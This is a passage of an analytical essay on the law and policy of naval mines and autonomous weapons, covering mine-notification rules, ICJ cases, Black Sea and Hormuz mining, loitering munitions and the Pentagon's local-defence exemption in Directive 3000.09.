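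The San Remo Manual also requires states to record where they lay mines, to neutralise those that break loose, and to remove or disarm them when hostilities end. Anyone who lays armed mines, or arms mines already in place, must notify others unless the mines can detonate only against military objectives. Because this exception depends on the mine's target profile, a navy could lay a weapon like CAPTOR in secret, and other states would have to trust a profile they cannot inspect. The Newport Manual (2023), a later restatement, does not prescribe a means of notification, which could range from diplomatic notes to public announcements.

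Peacetime law on naval mines takes supervision into account. According to Chatham House, a state may lay armed mines in its own territorial sea in peacetime if it gives notice and does not hamper foreign ships' right of passage. "Controlled" mines, which stay inactive until their owner arms them, probably require no notice there. Most states regard armed mines in international waters as unlawful in peacetime. The United States claims an exception for self-defence, provided that its forces stay in the area to warn ships and remove or disarm the mines once the danger has passed.

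### Corfu Channel and Nicaragua

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The following month, British forces swept the channel without Albania's consent and found 22 contact mines. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them, given how closely it watched its coast, and had warned no one. The court based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity" rather than Hague Convention VIII, which applies in wartime. It also found that the British sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty.

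The Nicaragua case involved offensive mining. In early 1984, people acting on American instructions laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports. The ICJ ruled in 1986 that the United States had used force unlawfully and violated Nicaragua's sovereignty. It also found that the United States had committed a separate breach of customary law by failing to disclose the existence and location of the mines.

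In both judgments, the court considered whose waters the mines were in and whether ships had received a warning, not how the mines worked. A rule that exempted fixed weapons in a state's own waters might have exempted the Corfu minefield, the deadlier of the two, but the duty to warn applied to both, whether their purpose was defensive or offensive.

Blame is harder to assign when a minefield lies in busy waters and several navies are nearby. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ considered whether Iran had laid the mine that damaged the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* in the Gulf in 1988. Moored mines in the same area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones, which the court found "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A ship's combat system can record what it fired at and when, but a mine destroys itself, so the layer may be the only party with a record.

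### The Black Sea since 2022

Both Russia and Ukraine appear to have mined the Black Sea since Russia's full-scale invasion. The Estonian cargo ship *Helt* sank off Odesa on 3 March 2022, allegedly after a drifting mine hit it while it was at anchor. That September, a mine that had apparently come loose from its mooring damaged a Romanian minesweeper. Explosions attributed to mines damaged at least three neutral merchant ships in autumn 2023. Plotnikov, who collects these cases, also cites a report from April 2022 that mines and wrecks had stranded 84 ships and 500 seafarers in Ukrainian ports. Turkey, Romania and Bulgaria began clearing mines together in 2024.

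Russia's security service said that hundreds of Ukrainian mines had broken their cables near Ukrainian ports, while Ukraine accused Russia of setting mines adrift and said that Russia had seized some Ukrainian mines after occupying Crimea in 2014. In May 2022 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, warned of floating mines off Romania and Turkey without saying who had laid them. Plotnikov states that no commercial ship has ever hit a Ukrainian mine in Ukrainian waters. This is hard to reconcile with the same article's conclusion that nobody can yet say which side's mines hit which ships.

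Leonid Zaliubovsky, head of the Ukrainian Navy Command's legal branch, says Ukraine laid only anchored mines around key ports and told Russia about them. If so, the minefields were about as close to local defence as mines can be. Any mines that broke loose would still have endangered neutral ships hundreds of kilometres away, unless a working device made them harmless. Neither Ukraine nor Russia has disclosed whether its mines had such a device. Later reports describe Ukraine mining Russian-held harbours in Crimea, so its navy may have used mines for both local defence and offence in the same war.

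Ukraine's public notice in February 2022 closed its ports but did not mention mines. Plotnikov concludes that this would breach Hague Convention VIII if Ukraine were a party, but that it is arguable whether it breached the looser customary duty. The closure gave shipowners a clear enough reason to avoid Ukrainian ports, but it did not warn ships off Romania about drifting mines.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

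After the United States and Israel went to war with it in February 2026, Iran publicly said it had planted mines in international and Omani waters in the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. In June, the International Maritime Organization estimated that there were 80 mines in the strait's established shipping lanes (Wittels, Smith and Longley, 2026, *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes*). Ships had by then moved to two other channels, one along Oman's coast under American coordination and one nearer Iran under Iranian control.

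Mines sharply reduced traffic, although missiles and drones also deterred shipowners. About 25 ships crossed on 18 June, a two-month high according to The Maritime Executive's *JMIC Warns of Confirmed Mine in Hormuz as Uncertainties Continue*. Before the war, about 135 crossed each day (Lin and Eqbali, 2026, *Shipping groups want mines cleared, TSS restored for normal Hormuz traffic*). The IMO evacuated 136 stranded ships with 2,900 seafarers by the alternative routes before pausing the operation.

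Under an interim peace agreement in June, Iran promised to remove the mines within 30 days. American forces ended up clearing the established lanes in a four-month operation with divers, sonar-equipped underwater drones and explosive charges. On 27 August, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, announced that the lanes were clear. That day, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues warnings to merchant ships, still saw a risk from drifting or uncharted mines, according to *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026).

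The number of mines Iran laid remains uncertain. By early September, maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes in the conflict and only one mine sighting, by a Pakistani survey vessel, according to a *Financial Times* investigation relayed in Stephen (2026), *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*. Insurance for a typical supertanker could nevertheless cost about $10 million, up to ten times the pre-war level. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have since reported repeated mine strikes, most recently on three tankers in a single night (Reuters, 2026, *Iran's Revolutionary Guards Say Three Oil Tankers Hit Naval Mines*). Naval experts doubt such claims, according to a November report by Stickings and Watkins (2026), *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*. In September, US Central Command said that Iranian weapons other than mines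 had hit one of the tankers the Guards had reported as mined (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Rejects Iran’s Mine Claim as Hormuz Shipping Threat Remains Severe*).

If the American accounts are right, Iran has kept trying to lay mines. US forces struck rocket launchers on Larak Island on 30 August as crews prepared to fire mines into the strait. On 4 December, Central Command announced that it had destroyed a second Iranian mine-laying sea drone (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists*). Iran most likely laid some mines and exaggerates their effect. American statements are not neutral either, since Washington wants shipowners to return.

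*Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says* (Schuler, 2026) reports that, according to the US Navy's top officer in July, Iran aimed to push merchant ships into lanes near its shore, where it could control them and collect tolls. If that was Iran's only aim, the mining would violate the rule against laying mines solely to intercept commerce, at least in the customary form that Chatham House describes. Iran could answer that enemy warships also use the Strait of Hormuz. A stronger objection is that belligerents may not mine an international strait that overlaps a neutral state's territorial sea, and part of the strait is Omani. The duty to warn works badly here because Hague Convention VIII has no rule against false or exaggerated warnings, and a government that wants to close a strait can do so partly by announcing mines that may not exist.

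Drones that lay mines also make the distinction between fixed and mobile weapons less clear, because an uncrewed boat can carry a stationary weapon into waters its owner does not control. Plotnikov imagines a sea drone that itself waits at anchor near an enemy coast, programmed to attack any vessel with the characteristics of an enemy warship. Plotnikov would apply the 1907 duty of removal, so the state that placed the drone would have to retrieve it when the war ended.

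## Mobile strike weapons, and how their scope differs

A naval mine stays in place until a ship comes near, while a mobile strike weapon travels to an area and searches for ships. Its search equipment need not be advanced. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that a loitering munition may have the same kind of sensor and software as an ordinary homing missile. The two differ in how long they fly and how much area they cover, which determines how much the person launching them has to know about the target.

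The first homing weapon, a German torpedo of the Second World War called the Wren, ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a propeller. A submarine crew had to find a ship before firing, because a Wren launched into empty sea would have been wasted. Scharre and Horowitz compare two modern weapons that attack radars, only one of which has this limit. The American HARM missile flies up to 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres per hour. It is in the air for about four and a half minutes, so the pilot must know of a target radar before firing. The Israeli Harpy can travel 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres per hour. It stays up for at least 2.7 hours, long enough to be launched without a known target.

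Homing weapons are not fully under control either, since most cannot be recalled. In a *New York Times* article by Lipton (2023), Scharre compares them to an attack dog that police send after a suspect. The police have chosen that suspect, whereas a person using a searching weapon chooses only an area, a time and a description of the target.

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) became operational on American surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. GAO, Congress's audit office, put its range at about 250 nautical miles (463 kilometres) in *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981). A large warship's own sensors reach about 30 nautical miles and a submarine's about 10, according to the Naval Submarine League. To use the missile's full range, crews had to rely on reports from satellites,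 patrol aircraft and direction-finding stations. The Navy built computers to combine these reports, which cut the delay between sensor and shooter from several hours to usually less than one, according to the Naval Gazing blog post *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020).

Delay matters because the target keeps moving. Commander Cuccias, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985), gave the radius of the circle that a searcher has to cover as

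*r* = *r*₀ + *vt*

where *r*₀ is the error in the original report, *v* the target's speed and *t* the age of the report. Suppose that the report was exact, that the target sails at 30 knots and that the missile takes half an hour to arrive. If the report was an hour old at launch, the radius is 45 nautical miles and the circle covers about 21,800 square kilometres. If it was three hours old, the circle covers about 119,000. The Navy's faster computers thus did more to limit where the missile might strike than a better seeker could have done.

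As TASM neared the target's expected position, it began a winding search. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference page on the missile family, a passive receiver scanned for enemy radar emissions and an active radar locked on to a ship. The receiver was meant to keep the missile from attacking the first ship it came across, but it worked only if the target's radar was on. Naval Gazing also notes reports that the receiver could recognise only the height-finding radar of one Soviet class, which had two ships.

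The crew, then, chose an intended target, a direction and a search pattern, and the seeker determined which ship the missile hit. Naval Gazing describes a 1980s simulation in which the Navy fired 139 missiles. The Navy's goal was for 90 per cent to hit the intended ship. Seventeen did, 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships, and the rest presumably hit nothing. Nearly four in five of the missiles that hit a ship therefore hit the wrong one. These figures come from a single simulation and depend on how many ships its designers included, but they are consistent with GAO's finding that identifying distant ships was one of the Navy's weakest skills.

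Whether TASM was an autonomous weapon is open to argument. Scharre and Horowitz class it as a loitering munition, which makes it autonomous. But the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon rests on intent, and the Navy intended TASM for a particular ship. Classing it as autonomous seems better. By Scharre and Horowitz's own account, an ordinary homing missile is semi-autonomous because the crew fires it so that only the chosen target will be in view when its seeker switches on. A crew could not ensure that in a circle of 20,000 square kilometres.

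Cuccias asked in 1985 whether the Navy had bought a missile it could not use at sea, because a crew could not know if neutral ships were near the target. Cuccias proposed sending an uncrewed aircraft to search the area around the target by radar and then inspect the ship most likely to be the target, so that a person could identify it before launch.

The Navy retired TASM in the 1990s and converted the missiles to attack targets on land. Scharre (2014) reports in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* that officers have said nobody properly understood how to use TASM, but he warns that this evidence is anecdotal. The end of the Soviet threat would have been reason enough to retire it. The Navy is now developing a new anti-ship version, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, which had no operational tests in fiscal year 2024, according to DOT&E.

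### Harpy

Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any radar that meets its criteria. The crew chooses the area, the launch time and the kind of radar, but does not know whether the weapon will find a radar or which one it will hit.

Harpy can recognise its targets more easily than TASM could, because an air-defence radar can be identified by its signal, and a military radar is a military objective by nature. But the signal does not show what is near the antenna. A radar next to an apartment block matches the target profile as well as one in a desert, so whoever chooses the area must judge the risk of civilian harm.

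Harpy is widely accepted as autonomous, but it had few imitators. Scharre noted in 2014 that the technology was decades old, yet Harpy was the only wide-area search-and-attack weapon in service, while many countries had built active protection systems for vehicles. Harpy's successor, the Harop, put a person back in charge of choosing targets, as did the later version of LOCAAS, an American loitering weapon that never entered service. Scharre thought militaries held back out of self-interest. A weapon with a link to its operator is less likely to hit friendly forces or be wasted, and commanders dislike both.

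Scharre also identified an exception to this reasoning. Once an enemy jams the link, the weapon can either attack only fixed targets that a person has already picked or search for targets on its own. Jamming has since become routine in Ukraine, so the exception now covers a large share of combat.

### LRASM

In 2013, an American B-1 bomber launched a prototype of Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) off southern California. As Markoff (2014) reported in the *New York Times*, operators directed the missile at first, but it cut contact with them halfway to its destination. It then struck one of three ships, an uncrewed freighter 260 feet long.

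Markoff wrote that the missile "decided" which ship to attack. gCaptain, a maritime news site, describes a weapon designed to find and destroy specific targets within groups of ships, which suggests that a person specifies the target. The two accounts are compatible, because a missile that looks for one particular freighter among three vessels also has to tell them apart. LRASM was semi-autonomous if the crew's instructions described that freighter, but autonomous if they described only a kind of ship and left the missile to select one in the area the crew had chosen.

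Scharre and Horowitz object to treating every seeker as a device that selects targets, because autonomous weapons would then have existed since the Wren and there would be nothing new to discuss. Their objection holds for the Wren, but LRASM is a harder case because it flies much further, which gives the targeted ships more time to move and other ships more time to arrive.

American policy also lets a person choose a group instead of a single target. Directive 3000.09 gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example, and a missile that picks one ship out of that group still counts as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) tests this rule with an invented case on land. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time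 the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. The same could happen at sea, where a flotilla that disperses at 30 knots for 20 minutes can spread over a circle about 37 kilometres wide, with fishing boats and merchant ships among the warships. A missile that kept searching that area would still be classed as semi-autonomous, even though it would be searching as TASM did.

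### Armed boats and drones since 2022

Ukraine's sea drones are the best-known armed uncrewed boats, and people appear to choose their targets. *From technology to law*, an article on their legal status, lists an attack on Sevastopol in October 2022 that reportedly damaged a Russian frigate and a minesweeper. In 2024, Magura V5 drones reportedly sank a corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship, and later reports credited Magura drones with shooting down a helicopter and a fighter jet. The article finds that publicly known designs keep a person in or on the loop, though secret programmes may differ. If the Magura does keep a person in control, it is a remotely piloted weapon with a range of hundreds of kilometres, and its reach alone does not make it autonomous.

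The legal status of such a boat is more disputed. The US Navy's legal handbook accepts that a warship's crew may operate it remotely. *From technology to law* argues that the law of the sea requires a crew on board, so an uncrewed boat that can use force is a weapon. The 2025 edition of the Newport Manual likewise classifies Russia's and Ukraine's explosive boats as weapons. The classification matters in practice because vessels have a duty to look for shipwrecked sailors after a fight, as UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) points out, and an exploding boat could hardly do so.

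The Russian V2U, a flying drone, is a stronger candidate for a mobile autonomous strike weapon. Just Security dates its deployment to February 2025 and reports that Ukrainian intelligence describes it as an autonomous loitering munition. It reportedly uses AI to find, select and attack targets, even where jamming blocks radio control. If this is accurate, its crew chooses a launch point, an area and the kinds of object to look for, but nobody chooses the individual vehicle it hits. However, the claim comes from Russia's enemy in the war, and wreckage showing that a drone carried the necessary computer can hardly prove that it attacked without an operator's approval.

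A similar dispute over Libya remains unresolved. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces without a data connection to an operator, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes that they acted autonomously. Weapons can also be used with more human control than their marketing describes. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision on each target. As with the Super aEgis II sentry gun, the drone's category depends on how its owner uses it.

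Just Security found no report that the US military has authorised a fully autonomous offensive weapon. It names one project that could eventually produce one, Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis. Little else is public about which decisions these craft would make without human input.

American armed boats also have defensive roles. In 2014, the US Office of Naval Research tested 13 uncrewed boats as an escort, and UNIDIR observed that such boats could take a defensive posture despite their offensive capabilities. An escort boat's operators might let it fire in self-defence if they lose contact with it. Scharre counts any uncrewed vehicle with that permission as an autonomous weapon. The boat's permission to fire resembles that of a ship's gun, but the boat may be far from the ship and has nobody on board to notice a mistake.

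The Pentagon does not divide its programmes into local defence and offensive autonomy. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, due to reach an initial capability by October 2027, has an approved mission of building cheap uncrewed systems on a large scale. The mission statement, as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), also does not distinguish defence from attack.

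### Area multiplied by time

Multiplying the area in which each weapon could attack by the hours it is active gives a simple comparison of their scope. The figures below are illustrative round numbers, not measurements of particular weapons.

| Weapon | Area | Hours active | Area × time (km²-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun reaching 1.5 km, on for one hour | 7.1 km² | 1 | 7 |
| The same gun, on for 90 days | 7.1 km² | 2,160 | 15,300 |
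| Torpedo mine reaching 1 km, active for 180 days | 3.1 km² | 4,320 | 13,600 |
| Drone searching 50 by 50 km for six hours | 2,500 km² | 6 | 15,000 |
| Air defence missile reaching 250 km, on for one hour | 196,000 km² | 1 | 196,000 |

In normal use, the gun scores about 2,000 times lower than the drone, which supports the intuition that local defence is different. But the mine scores almost as high as the drone even though it stays in place. This fits Scharre and Horowitz's view that torpedo mines are closer to loitering munitions than to ordinary mines. UNIDIR wondered whether the American CAPTOR torpedo mine had raised so little concern about human control partly because of its limited mobility. If so, people were considering the area the mine covers but not how long it operates.

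The gun's low score also depends on how long the crew leaves it in automatic mode. If they left it in that mode for a 90-day deployment, it would score slightly higher than the drone. The long-range air defence missile scores highest, although its purpose is to defend.

Multiplying this product by the average number of other vessels per square kilometre gives the total time, in ship-hours, that those vessels spend where the weapon could attack them. Each ship-hour is an opportunity for the weapon to encounter something it should not attack. With one merchant ship per 100 square kilometres, the total is 0.07 ship-hours for the gun's hour, 136 for the mine's half-year and 150 for the drone's flight.

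Traffic density matters more than the difference between the mine and the drone. In a remote ocean with one ship per 10,000 square kilometres, the drone's exposure falls from 150 ship-hours to 1.5. Some experts expect autonomous weapons to appear first at sea because the sea is relatively empty. UNIDIR replies that the strategically important parts, such as the Red Sea and the waters around disputed islands, are crowded or contested. Navies are likely to want the weapons in those waters.

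The measure overstates the drone's exposure in one respect, because the drone does not scan its whole area at once. If it flies at 150 kilometres per hour and its sensor covers a strip two kilometres wide, in six hours it scans 1,800 of the 2,500 square kilometres, each part once, whereas the mine monitors its small circle the entire time. But the commander cannot know which ships the drone will pass over, so must judge all 2,500 square kilometres before the launch.

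### Recognition, number of shots and stopping the weapon

The area and time give the number of opportunities for a mistake, and the quality of recognition determines how many become attacks. If a weapon meets *n* ships that it should leave alone and mistakes each for a target with probability *q*, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

On the scanning figures above, the drone passes over 18 merchant ships. If it misidentifies one in a hundred, the chance of at least one mistake is about 17 per cent, and if it misidentifies one in a thousand, about 2 per cent. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but software tends to repeat its errors, so a drone that misidentifies a type of freighter once will probably do so again. A torpedo mine that screens out surface ships, as CAPTOR did, has a *q* close to zero for merchant traffic, so its score of 13,600 overstates the danger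 to civilians.

The number of shots a weapon carries limits the damage it can do by mistake. A torpedo mine and a single-use drone can each make one wrong attack, while a ship's gun could make about ten before it emptied its drum. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) warns that in the worst case a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until its magazine was empty, possibly over a wide area. He adds that every weapon of the same type may have the same fault. Launching hundreds of single-use drones could therefore lead to many wrong attacks, even though each drone carries only one warhead.

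The remaining factor is how soon a person can intervene. In Scharre's account, the damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. An operator beside a ship's gun can stop it within seconds. If that takes ten seconds, the gun's exposure after a failure begins is about 0.02 square-kilometre-hours, even if the ship has left it on for 90 days. The first wrong burst may be over before anyone reacts, so supervision is more reliable at preventing a second mistake than the first, and it works only if someone notices the failure.

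A drone or mine without a link gives its owner no such chance. UNIDIR identifies a conflict between usefulness and control, especially under water. A weapon that does not communicate is harder to find and jam, but its owner cannot update its orders or check whether it still works. Mobile weapons can have links, however, and operators can use one to redirect the Block IV Tomahawk, used against land targets, in flight. A strike drone with a working link and an attentive operator can be easier to stop than a minefield that its owner laid outside its own harbour.

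## The view that local defence is a separate and acceptable category

Some scholars treat the difference in scope between a ship's gun and a searching drone as a difference in kind. They hold that governments can accept automatic defence against incoming weapons while restricting or banning autonomous weapons that travel out to find targets. The US Department of Defense has based its approval process for autonomous weapons on a similar distinction since 2012.

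### The case at its strongest

The case for accepting local defence is clearest when a frigate uses an automatic gun against several sea-skimming missiles. When missiles arrive together, nobody can approve each shot in time. A missile is a military objective by nature and has nobody aboard, and no civilian object flies at 900 metres per second just above the waves. The enemy has already chosen to use force, so the gun affects only whether that attack succeeds. The gun is effective out to about 1.5 kilometres. The officers who switched it on are aboard the ship, where they can monitor the surrounding traffic and switch the gun off, and their own lives are at stake.

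Several common objections to autonomous weapons have little force against local defence. Shooting down a missile normally kills no one, so the objection that a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies rarely applies. A captain who activates a ship's gun knows roughly where it will fire and at what kind of object, which weakens the objection that a commander cannot foresee what the weapon will strike. If something goes wrong, investigators know who activated the gun. Forbidding automatic fire would leave sailors to die in attacks that the gun could have stopped.

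The argument depends on both low risk and a lack of time. Lack of time alone would permit too much, because a commander could also use it to justify a fast strike on a distant mobile missile launcher. If low risk were the only reason, it would not explain why an operator shouldn't approve each shot when there is time, as there often is against a single subsonic missile.

### What thirty countries already did

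Scharre and Horowitz, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued from existing practice. They listed 30 countries that employed or were developing at least one defensive system with a supervised autonomous mode. The list ranged from the United States, Russia and China to Bahrain, Chile and New Zealand. Elsewhere they described all 30 as users, which the list does not fully support. SIPRI's later, broader count was 89 countries.

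Scharre and Horowitz found that armed forces used these systems under narrow conditions. The weapons defended bases and vehicles with people in them and fired at objects rather than people, and operators supervised the weapons in real time. The only possible exception was a South Korean sentry robot, and sources disagreed on whether it could shoot at people without authorisation. Because the operators were in the same base or vehicle as the weapon, they could also shut down the hardware if the software failed or an enemy hacked it. Scharre and Horowitz thought live supervision and physical access together were perhaps the most important condition. They accepted that an operator might be too slow to prevent a first wrong shot.

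They concluded that any rule covering weapons in wide use for decades "without significant concerns" probably failed to single out what was new, which they took to be weapons that search a wide area.

The survey gives stronger evidence that local defence is a separate category than that it is acceptable. It deliberately sets aside the legal and moral questions, and long use is evidence of safety only if the weapons have rarely gone wrong. Patriot, one of its examples, fired on allied aircraft by mistake in 2003.

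### Graded human control

Daniele Amoroso, a scholar of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, reached a similar result by moral argument in 2021. They identified three purposes of human control. A person must be able to stop a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians. Someone must be answerable in criminal law when a weapon does what would be a war crime if a person did it. People, not machines, must make the decisions that affect anyone's life, body or property.

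How much control these purposes demand depends on what the weapon does, where it does it and how. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a scale of five levels, adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
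4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals set in advance, without further human involvement.

They would set level 1 or 2 as the default for every weapon, and states would have to agree internationally on each exception. They would allow level 4 only for weapons whose sole function is defence against objects, and their sample rule also requires the surroundings to be sufficiently structured, meaning predictable. They reject level 5 unless the limits on space and time are so tight that each strike still reflects a person's decision. They want more human control over weapons that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm, because the behaviour of these weapons is harder to predict.

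Automatic guns such as Phalanx and missile defences such as Iron Dome can pass this test, but their operators need more than an off switch. They need to know what the system is about to attack and why. They also need training in how it fails, since people who can only veto a machine's choices tend to trust it too much. A state that wants an exception must also notify other states and justify the exception.

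Applied strictly, the model would require different levels of human control for the same gun, depending on whether its target has people in it. For inhabited targets such as attack aircraft and speedboats, Amoroso and Tamburrini want level 3 control, in which a person approves each attack, even on an empty ocean. Phalanx cannot make that distinction, because both jets and missiles can fit its target profile. The crew could raise the minimum speed until jets no longer qualified, but the gun would then ignore subsonic missiles too. That might be tolerable, since those are the missiles a crew has most time to handle manually.

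The strict default also has a political drawback, because a treaty of this kind would make a ship's automatic mode unlawful until governments had agreed on the exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect the prospect of exceptions to reassure states that rely on such defences, but a navy might prefer a rule that doesn't make its last line of defence depend on a negotiation.

### The American rule of 2012

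Amoroso and Tamburrini regarded the first version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 as close to what they wanted, apart from the power it gave senior officials to approve exceptions. That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), banned no weapon. It determined who had to approve one. A lethal autonomous weapon could go through ordinary procurement if operators supervised it and its intended use met four conditions:

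- The purpose was "local defense".
- The attacks it intercepted were "time-critical or saturation attacks".
- It protected a manned installation, or was aboard the manned vehicle, ship or aircraft it protected.
- It did not select humans as targets.

Any other lethal autonomous weapon needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking American officer, before formal development and again before the armed forces could field it. A strike drone that found its own targets therefore needed senior review and a ship's gun did not, but the Pentagon could lawfully buy either. Senior approval could also permit a sentry gun that shot at people.

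The 2012 text defined a supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition allows for a first wrong shot, as does Scharre and Horowitz's 2015 paper. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the directive, so the paper and the directive are not independent arguments for the same category.

Both this version and the later one exclude mines. A torpedo waiting in a capsule on the seabed is a mine, so it is presumably exempt from a review that would apply to an autonomous drone carrying the same torpedo.

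### What changed in 2023

The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2017 without substantive change and revised it in January 2023. Horowitz, by then the Pentagon official responsible for policy on emerging capabilities, called the revisions "relatively minor", according to the news site Breaking Defense, but those affecting local defence were larger. The table compares the 2012 text with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) on when a lethal, supervised autonomous weapon can skip the senior review.

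| Condition | 2012 | 2023, defending places and vehicles with people | 2023, defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Local defence | Local defence | "Defending" |
| Kind of attack | Time-critical or saturation | Time-critical or saturation | Any |
| Position of the weapon | Aboard the platform, or in static defence of an installation | May be elsewhere on the same network | Not specified |
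| Permitted targets | Anything except people | "Materiel" (military equipment) | "Materiel" |

The extension to networked defence allows a launcher in one place to protect a ship or base in another. An escort could fire automatically at missiles heading for a carrier, which is useful if the escort is better placed to hit them. The extension also removes the condition that Scharre and Horowitz gave the most weight, that the operator is next to the weapon and can disable it by hand.

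Breaking Defense, which interviewed Scharre, concluded that the weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody is on site. The text is less clear. A supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can intervene, and a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or ask for instructions. But the text does not explicitly require a defensive weapon to cease fire when it loses its link. The 2012 version explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if communications were lost. The 2023 version omits this rule.

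The exemption for uncrewed vehicles departs further from the original case. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it wandered close to an enemy tank formation, it could open fire, and its makers would never have needed senior approval.

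An uncrewed boat that sails towards an enemy port could use the same exemption to fire at whatever attacks it, even though its own side chose to enter those waters. No crew would die if the boat sank, so the strongest reason for automatic fire would not apply, and the attack may be slow enough for a remote operator to respond.

Officials must document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use or modify the weapon outside the exemption without the senior approval it was originally exempt from. Both safeguards depend on the Pentagon's own description of how it intends to use the weapon.

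### Human Rights Watch's criticism

Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, reviewed the 2023 text of the directive with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. They accept that an exception for local defence against objects "may be legitimate". They describe the exempt weapons as semi-autonomous, but the directive classes them as autonomous. The concession is substantial under the directive's classification, because it covers weapons that select their own targets.

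Critics object to the rules around the exception. The directive prohibits no autonomous weapon, so one that targets people remains possible with senior approval. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's revision supports the concern about waivers, because the 2012 version did not let a waiver remove the legal review and the 2023 waiver clause has no such limit. A separate paragraph still requires legal reviews when the armed forces acquire a weapon, so the omission may be harmless.

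Human Rights Watch also objects to the 2023 definition of "unintended engagement". It covers force "against" things the operators did not mean to target, while the 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage" to them. For a naval gun, the change would matter when stray shells hit a neighbouring ship. The objection seems overstated, since the new definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

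The complaint about secrecy is stronger. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon refused to discuss how the process applied to any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials read the exemptions narrowly or fit most new weapons into them. Congress has since passed a provision on the notification of waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). But a weapon that officials judge to be exempt needs no waiver, so these notices would not reveal it.

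### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers". It does not mention local defence or specify changes to the exemptions.

The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest known to the public. The Pentagon could have issued a new one without announcing it, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. The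 second question matters for ship defences because the aircraft nearest to a warship are often its own.

A revision might also have to define what counts as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. A networked defence would then be one large weapon spread over many ships, which would be hard to describe as local.

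### Missile defence in the Anthropic dispute

The same question of where to draw the line arose earlier in 2026 in a dispute over a commercial contract. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, rejected changes to its Pentagon contract that would have removed safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models and took coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

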